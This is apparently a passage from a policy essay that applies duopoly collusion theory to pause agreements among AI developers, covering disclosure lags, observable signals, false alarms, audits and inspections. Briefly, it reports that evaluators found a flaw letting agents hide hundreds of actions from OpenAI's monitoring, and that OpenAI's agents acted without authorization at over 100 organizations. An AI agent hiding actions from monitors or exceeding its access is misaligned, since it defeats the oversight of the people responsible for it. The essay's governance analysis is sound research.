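But a long training run doesn't commit a developer the way a month's output commits a firm in the duopoly. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can stop a run and later continue from the last copy. They can also move chips between jobs, so although their total computing power changes slowly, its division among frontier training, smaller experiments and customers' requests can change quickly.

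Δ and the size of the temptation therefore depend on what the developers promise. If they agreed not to build new data centers, a company would need a year or more to gain much from cheating, and the construction would be hard to hide. But a company could start cheating within hours if the agreement were not to train certain models on chips the developers already own.

Even a short head start could be valuable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks of secret training would close about half the gap for a rival three months behind.

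### How late the news arrives

The table lists the cases in which at least one date is known. Each lag runs from the action to its first public disclosure.

| What the developer did | Date of action | Date of disclosure | Reporting lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused an internal deployment | Before July 20 | July 20, after the pause had ended | At least the length of the pause |
| Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations | July 23 | August 31 | 39 days |
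| OpenAI paused some RL for two weeks | Probably by August 4 | August 18 | Probably 14 days or more |
| OpenAI ended the hold on its largest planned RL run | August 28 | September 1 | 4 days |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | September 20 | By September 25 | 5 days or less |
| OpenAI resumed that training | October 1 | October 23 | 22 days |
| Anthropic decided to delay pretraining | Before October 26 | October 26 | Unknown |

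The August 4 date is an inference. When OpenAI announced the two-week pause, it said its largest run "remains on hold", which suggests the rest of the training had already resumed. If so, the pause began at least two weeks before the announcement. OpenAI made the end of the longer hold public in *Path to Astra*, a post about the model's hacking abilities and the safeguards it required.

The lags range from a few days to 39 days, which is nearly as long as the delay Amodei considers very substantial. They also follow no schedule, so a rival can't tell whether silence means nothing has changed or the news hasn't come out yet.

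When OpenAI paused in September, the public learned within days that it had stopped, but did not learn until October 23 that it had started again. For 22 days after OpenAI resumed, twice the length of the pause itself, a rival that relied on public statements would have believed that OpenAI was still paused. If the rival had paused in response, it would have waited three weeks too long. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, and it had not promised other companies that it would stay paused.

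The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic disclosed its training delay in the prospectus it filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public. Among the risk factors, Anthropic wrote that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. Few people seem to have noticed. Lotz (2026) covered the delay as news on November 30, 35 days after the filing, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Information can thus be public for weeks before most outsiders act on it.

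These figures probably understate how late outsiders usually learn of changes in training. They include only changes that the developers chose to disclose, and outsiders may never learn of the others. Most of the dates also come from the developers.

### What the announcements leave open

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date, and they won't see pretraining begin. The blog accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but Anthropic supplied both the old date and the new one.

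A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one group of models and might need its chips for the later stages of their training anyway. Outsiders then couldn't tell a deliberate pause from an ordinary gap between two pretraining runs. Another commenter replies that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

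Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much work a pause covers. OpenAI said its August pause affected RL on its latest models intended for deployment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a pause in "frontier training efforts", and CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reported that OpenAI had paused much of its model development. A rival trying to match the pause would have had to guess which description was most accurate.

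Both companies also kept doing related work. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, the month the company announced the pause. Help Net Security links the long-term rise to greater use of coding agents and more available computing power. A count of experiments therefore wouldn't have revealed the pause, although the record is compatible with it, since the experiments could have been small or concerned with safety. UA.News reports that Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for part of the delay.

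Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### What outsiders can see for themselves

The duopolists can watch the market price, which moves continuously and doesn't depend on what either firm announces. AI developers have no single equivalent, so they have to combine evidence from several sources. Some of it arrives in sudden events and some gradually.

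The release of a much stronger model is a sudden event that clearly identifies its developer. Outsiders learn from it that training took place, but little about when. Altman was already showing Astra to important customers in early August, about a month before its release on September 3. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June.

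Releases can also continue during a pause in training. Anthropic released two new models on November 9, after deciding to delay its next pretraining run. An outsider who looked only at its releases would have seen no slowdown. Several weeks without a release isn't good evidence of a pause either, because a company training at full speed may go that long between releases.

Benchmark scores, which measure how well models perform on standard tests, add detail about what a released model can do, but they don't show whether the developer is training a successor to that model.

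OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure that could track progress more closely. It shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. UA.News reports that OpenAI has promised to publish its results regularly. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes OpenAI's release of figures for its models over time.

A regular series would show gradual progress in batches, like the periodic price reports that help the duopolists. But OpenAI would produce the figures itself and could choose which models to include. Pachocki also acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so the public couldn't easily use it to compare OpenAI with Anthropic.

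**Power use and computing power.** Outsiders can sometimes estimate how much electricity a data center uses. This information arrives gradually, and they can link it to a developer if they know whose models run there. But they can't tell from electricity use what the chips are doing. During a pause, a company can use them to handle customers' requests or run small experiments. Safety work also needs computing power. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

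Researchers can also estimate the total computation used to train a model by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's speed, the share of that speed achieved in training and the length of the run. For closed models, whose developers keep technical details private, they may have to guess several of these numbers. No independent estimate appears to be public for the closed models involved in the 2026 pauses.

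Even if outsiders could estimate the total to within a factor of two, the estimate would be a poor test for a secret restart. Six weeks of extra training would increase the total for a 26-week run by only 23 percent, well within that margin. Outsiders would also usually have to wait until after the model's release to make the estimate.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, giving outsiders a continuous signal tied to a single developer. The shares rose by about 7 percent on November 30, when the delay made headlines. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the announcement. A secret training run would be even harder to detect from the share price, since investors wouldn't know about it either.

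Company filings are more useful because they arrive as separate documents and false statements in them carry legal consequences. But they may describe a training decision in only a sentence or two, as the October prospectus does.

The Hugging Face attack was a sudden event that alerted outsiders to the activity of an unreleased model. Such incidents may become more frequent when a developer trains and tests more agents, but their frequency also depends on how good the developer's security is. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, so a single incident is weak evidence that it has broken a promise to slow down.

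An employee could provide much stronger evidence by revealing a specific training run. Public warnings so far have been less specific. UA.News reports that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His accusation drew attention to the companies' general conduct but didn't show whether either had broken a particular commitment.

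| Signal | How it arrives | Does it identify the developer? | What it shows about current training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases and benchmark scores | Sudden events | Yes | Little, because the training may have ended months ago |
| Company posts and filings | Sudden events | Yes | Pauses and restarts, if the company discloses them |
| Security incidents | Sudden events | Usually, after an investigation | Some activity, but not its scale |
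| Leaks by employees | Sudden events | Yes | Potentially a great deal |
| Perplexity figures | Gradual progress, reported in batches | Yes | Progress on the models the company includes |
| Power use | Gradual information | If outsiders know who uses the site | How busy the site is, but not with what |
| New data centers and chip orders | Gradual information | Usually | Future capacity |
| Share price | Gradual information | Yes, if the company is listed | Almost nothing |
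| Estimates of training computation | Occasional estimates | Yes | A rough total, usually after release |

Nearly all of these signals identify the developer, whereas the duopolists' price reflects only their total output. It is harder to find out what the developer is doing now and whether that counts as the activity it promised to stop.

The second difficulty remains even with better access. In November, OpenAI agreed to admit four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, the research organization METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not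 verified the fixes.

Under a new rule, Anthropic says that for two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, so whether Anthropic has complied can depend on how the banned research is defined. An outsider could learn from usage records that researchers had used the model during those two weeks, but would still have to decide which kind of research they had been doing.

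## Whether the result applies to restraint among AI developers

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but called it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" to slow down (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). In July, Axios reported that industry leaders increasingly saw a need to slow down, but that no lab could risk doing so alone (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

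The duopoly theorem might explain why restraint among AI developers is difficult, since developers can change their training quickly and outsiders learn about the changes late. This is an inference from the theorem's conditions, because no published work appears to apply the theorem to them.

Several related models exist, including *To regulate or not* (2019), in which teams race through a series of rounds and divide each round's market in proportion to their speed. A team that skips safety precautions moves faster, but others may find out and refuse to use its product. If there are two teams and the unsafe one is twice as fast, it takes two-thirds of the market instead of half. A 25 percent chance of discovery cancels this advantage, if we ignore the cost of precautions and the prize for winning the race.

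*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms can only stop for good, and each learns of its rival's stop after a random delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that agree to pause AI development and pay for monitoring that may uncover a secret advance.

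In all of these models, news about a rival is accurate when it arrives, so a developer that keeps its promise is never wrongly suspected of breaking it. The models therefore include the harm from delay but leave out the false alarms that make collusion fail in the duopoly.

### Comparing the conditions

| In the duopoly | Among AI developers | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Firms change output quickly | True for training on existing chips, but not for new data centers | Limits on construction are easier to enforce than limits on training |
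| News arrives gradually | Some does, but leaks, releases and inspectors' findings are sudden events | Easier, if these events are much more common when someone cheats |
| The price can't show who cheated | Most evidence identifies the developer, but hidden training may not | Easier, if someone can penalize the cheat |
| Firms can punish only by lowering joint profit | Renewed racing harms everyone, but fines or lost contracts could target one developer | Depends on who can impose the penalty |
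| The same game repeats indefinitely | Technical leads last, and the race may end | Harder |

Developers most resemble the duopolists when they train on chips they already own, because they can stop or restart within hours. But some of the evidence about them arrives as sudden bad news, such as a leaked training log or the discovery of an undeclared data center. Such news can support a joint punishment even if developers act very quickly, as in the partnership that learns from losses.

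Hidden training is harder to attribute than a model release, which identifies its developer. A developer could rent chips through another company or use a data center that serves several customers. Inspectors who found an unexplained training run there would know that somebody had cheated but might not know who. Until someone traced the run, the other developers would be in the duopolists' position. They could at least look for contracts, payments and computer logs, whereas duopolists who see a low market price have nothing to investigate.

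Knowing who cheated helps only if someone can act on it. Customers could cancel contracts, or a government could impose a fine. If the developers' only response is to resume training, they punish themselves as well as the cheater. In Gan's example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race, so a race started by mistake lowers each country's payoff by 1.5.

The threat to race must also be credible. In Gan's model, a country that discovers its rival's secret advance does better to race than to wait, since waiting would leave it with a payoff of 0.6. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing can become so dangerous that a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium, so firms cannot credibly threaten one. They can still keep to a safe pace, because the risk of disaster discourages each firm from speeding up while its rival holds back.

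The biggest difference between AI development and the duopoly is that AI capabilities accumulate. A firm that cheats by producing more one week gains no advantage in the next week's market, but a developer that trains secretly ends up with a better model. *IAEA Solution* (2022) criticizes repeated-game models of arms competition for leaving out such lasting stocks of weapons or knowledge.

*Why I think pause is impossible* goes further, arguing that the race to superintelligence ends permanently once someone wins. The usual threat of losing future cooperation then does not deter developers, because the winner no longer needs anyone to cooperate.

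How much this matters depends on how soon the race might end and whether a developer can foresee the end. If the race ends at a random time, at a rate of 20 percent a year, developers value future cooperation as if the interest rate were 20 percentage points higher. With the running duopoly's payoffs and perfect evidence, the longest reporting lag at which Friedman's threat still works falls from 6.4 years to 2.1, which still leaves room for enforcement. But if a developer expects one more secret training run to decide the race, no later punishment will deter it.

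### When late disclosure does harm

Restraint can still be enforceable when disclosure is late. In the duopoly, quarterly reports can restore much of the gain from collusion, because firms judge three months of noisy prices together. AI developers could similarly benefit from waiting when they rely on weak evidence, such as a data center's electricity use. They gain nothing by waiting to act on an authentic training log, which is already conclusive.

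A lag does harm when a cheat can use it to build a lasting lead. Fudenberg and Koh show this in an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag L. If one firm races while the other keeps pace with safety research, the first builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the second finds out, where g is the safe pace as a fraction of full speed. The second firm can then race too, but it can't catch up because both firms have the same top speed.

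A simple case shows how long a lag the firms can tolerate. Let λ be the rate at which disaster strikes once the leader moves ahead of safety research, and let r be the interest rate. A firm's profit grows at a rate of α with its own capability and falls at a rate of β with its rival's. If λ is constant, the formula in Fudenberg and Koh implies that, for moderate values of λ, cheating doesn't pay when

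1/a − (1/a − 1/b) × e^(−aL) ≤ 1/(r − g(α − β)),

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The left side is the value of racing until the rival notices and then racing against it. The right side is the value of keeping to the safe pace. The table uses values from one of their examples (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2). The units of time are abstract, so the last column is easier to interpret.

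| Rate of disaster (λ) | Longest tolerable lag | Extra profit from cheating when the rival finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | Not applicable |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 84% |
| 1 or more | Any | Not applicable |

A longer lag never helps cooperation in this model, because the information is accurate when it arrives and the firms have no noise to average out. But firms can sometimes cooperate despite a lag. They can tolerate a longer one when racing is more dangerous, because a firm that cheats also risks losing everything.

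A delay in detecting violations that is tolerable at the start of a pause can become too long as the pause continues. Gan assumes that a country's computing power keeps growing while it pauses, so a secret program started later would catch up with the leader faster. In his example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. If inspectors take 10 months to discover a secret advance, the leader can respond in time at the start but not a year later.

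Developers can also exploit a lag by training in bursts. Suppose they agree to keep their chips off frontier training for a quarter, and an inspector estimates each company's total training computation at the end. Two weeks of secret full-speed training would use about 15 percent of a company's computing capacity for the 13 weeks. If the estimate has a standard error of 20 percent of that capacity, the burst raises the estimate by less than one standard error.

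For the duopolists, steady overproduction is more profitable than cheating in bursts. This may not hold for AI training, where one finished run can be worth much more than two half-finished ones. Developers can also save an unfinished run and resume it during the next burst. A useful quarterly report would therefore have to list individual runs or record peak use, since a quarterly total could hide bursts.

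Late news that a rival *has* stopped can be harmful too. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues, and the risk of disaster remains. If the rival learns of the stop too slowly, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. A developer that has paused therefore has reason to prove it quickly.

### What false alarms would cost

The models of AI races leave out false alarms, but the penalty formula from the partnership that learns from losses can include them. Suppose two developers each earn 2 a year more by pausing than by racing, and either could gain another 2 by training in secret. Alarms, such as a report of unexplained chip use, arrive at a rate of 0.25 a year if both keep their promise and 0.75 if one cheats. These numbers are hypothetical. To deter cheating, each alarm must cost each developer

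2/(0.75 − 0.25) = 4.

Even if both developers keep their promise, a false alarm occurs every four years on average. Each developer therefore loses 0.25 × 4 = 1 a year, which cuts the gain from cooperation from 2 to 1. The next table shows what happens when one of the assumptions changes.

| Case | Yearly gain from cheating | Alarms a year if both comply | Alarms a year if one cheats | Penalty per alarm | What remains of the cooperative payoff of 2 |
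|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 |
| Monitors catch more cheating | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Half an unrelated alarm more each year | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 4 | Nothing |
| A more valuable lead | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 6 | 0.5 |
| A lead worth twice as much | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |

Developers can have security incidents while keeping their promises, so alarms unrelated to cheating are a realistic problem. If an inspector treated every incident as a possible breach, the agreement could become worthless even if no one cheated.

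The developers must also have enough to lose. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a payoff of 1 a year forever is worth 10 today. The developers could therefore impose a penalty of 4 by ending the agreement with a probability of 40 percent after each alarm, and the agreement would last ten years on average. But if the race may also end, at a rate of 20 percent a year, and cooperation is worthless once it does, the future payoff is worth at most about 3.3. That is less than the penalty of 4, so even ending the agreement after every alarm wouldn't deter cheating.

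Enforcement would reduce the developers' payoffs much less if each alarm could be traced to one developer. Suppose each developer has its own alarm, with the same rates as in the starting example, and pays the other a fine of 4 whenever its alarm goes off. Honest developers would each pay 1 and receive 1 in an average year, so they would keep their full payoff of 2. The fines would still deter cheating, but a developer could profit from a false accusation against its rival, so someone independent would have to investigate the alarms.

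### Anthropic's conditional commitment

Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped this promise in February 2026, in version 3 of its policy on catastrophic risks. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

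Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
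- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until it matches their overall reduction in risk.

In Green and Porter's cartel, firms hold back until they receive bad news, but Anthropic's commitments take effect only after it receives strong evidence about its competitors, so it can continue if it lacks information. If it has three relevant competitors and an independent 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence that each is careful, its chance of getting that evidence for all three is only 51 percent. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to know whether either situation applies.

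The policy also gives rivals little incentive to slow down. Anthropic may stop delaying if a rival catches up, which is a mild threat. But a rival that stays behind gains only a slower leader, and it can't easily check whether Anthropic is delaying.

Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as they stood no more than 30 days earlier. If Anthropic determines that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Rivals can learn from these reports what Anthropic has built and how it manages the risk, but the policy doesn't require it to announce each new training run. An outside party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures.

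Rivals can't treat the policy as a fixed promise. Anthropic revised it four times between February and July 2026, and a revision can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defense of the change by someone who had pushed for it, points out that Anthropic could always revise its commitments. The old promise to pause was therefore weaker than many people thought. The new policy leaves Anthropic free to pause in other situations, as it did when it delayed pretraining in the autumn.

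### Evaluators and audits

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers embed outside evaluators in their companies, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to do so. Fudenberg and Koh support the idea in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, arguing that embedded evaluators could shorten or remove the lag between internal progress and public knowledge, which would make cheating less attractive.

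This works only if rivals receive the information. An evaluator who reports only to the host company may improve safety there, but its competitors learn nothing. An evaluator who examines one large training run may also miss another. To help enforce an agreement, evaluators would need access to all relevant computing work and permission to report a clear breach immediately, though they could save noisier evidence for a scheduled report. They could also publish whether a company had complied without revealing its technical secrets, much as the citric acid cartel's accountants checked members' sales figures.

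More transparency can make restraint harder to begin. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. When detection is faster, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. At intermediate levels of trust, improving transparency can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early. Further improvement restores it, because a firm that stops can then expect its rival to follow quickly.

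The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also gives a role to an external auditor, alongside internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An auditor assigned to one company can attribute a breach to that company. But the accord is voluntary, so no court will enforce it, and a company that fails an audit may lose little more than its reputation. Auditors would also need a precise limit on training to check compliance against.

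Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. A legal requirement makes the information from audits more dependable, but an annual audit helps enforce restraint only if it covers training records and a developer that breaks the agreement can't gain a decisive lead before the next audit.

Gan's example shows why the timing of inspections matters. The follower complies if it expects at least a 32 percent chance of discovery before it catches up, which takes 5.7 months after two years of pausing. If audits take place on a fixed date each year, the follower can start just after one and catch up well before the next. If inspections instead come at random, once a year on average, and always uncover cheating, the chance of discovery in time is about 38 percent. Leaving aside their cost, random inspections would therefore deter an advance that fixed annual audits would not. In the noisy duopoly,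 a fixed report date does less harm because cheating leaves no lasting lead.

### Counting chips and testing models

Some proposals would monitor the computing power itself. In Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario that Gan analyzes, the United States and China pause development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

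These rules would improve attribution by letting inspectors connect each chip to an owner. Discovering undeclared chips would also give inspectors a sudden warning, so they wouldn't have to infer hidden training from electricity use alone. But a chip count can't show what an approved cluster is doing, so the plan also includes audited training and transparent research. Gan notes that his monitoring cost excludes the security risk of letting a rival inspect sensitive facilities.

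Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed using safety test results instead. As Lawfare describes the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it. Other developers, once told, pause work on similar models until they can meet defined safety thresholds. A failed test gives everyone the same sudden news and identifies the model, but a developer could avoid triggering a pause by hiding a model or not testing it properly.

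Competition law may limit agreements among AI developers to show restraint. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concerns within the labs that coordination could attract antitrust scrutiny. According to Lawfare, a voluntary pause by one lab raises little concern because the relevant section of US antitrust law requires an agreement. The legal risk rises with how firmly the labs commit themselves, so a scheme strong enough to enforce restraint may also be the hardest to defend in court. Government authorization could reduce this conflict.

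### The case for and against enforceability

Monitoring doesn't have to be close to perfect to deter a secret advance. At the start of Gan's pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, and inspectors who would take an average of 31 months to find a secret advance still deter it. They have a 32 percent chance of finding it within the 12 months, and the follower would lose enough if caught that the attempt isn't worth the risk.

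The danger of racing may also encourage restraint. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* notes in its discussion that pausing could be the only equilibrium if even the losing side's AI could cause a catastrophe. Developers then wouldn't need to threaten each other. But they would have to agree that the danger was that great, and a developer that thought its own system was safe might still race.

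AI developers may also distrust one another's warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two labs that can each disclose private evidence of danger. If one lab suspects the other of exaggerating the risk, even strong evidence may not lead them to act together. Independent evaluators could help by examining the evidence as well as checking compliance.

Deterrence also leaves considerable risk. At the minimum level of monitoring in Gan's example, an attempted secret advance would still succeed 68 percent of the time. That monitoring is enough to deter a country that weighs the payoffs as Gan assumes, but not one that is more reckless or overestimates its chances. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium under this monitoring, so even a well-designed agreement can fail if each side expects the other to break it.

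The strongest objection is that leading developers may be too close together for an agreement to be worthwhile. Gan finds that a follower that starts six months behind with the same computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower requires 2.7 times as much monitoring as in his main example, and this much monitoring costs more than either side gains from cooperating. The agreement is worthwhile only if the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up.

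If monitoring cost half as much, that minimum would fall to about 3.4 months, and the same agreement would become worthwhile. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring cost for illustration, so his example can't show whether real developers could enforce a pause. But it suggests that cheaper inspections could matter as much as faster ones, since developers won't join an agreement that costs more to monitor than they gain from it.
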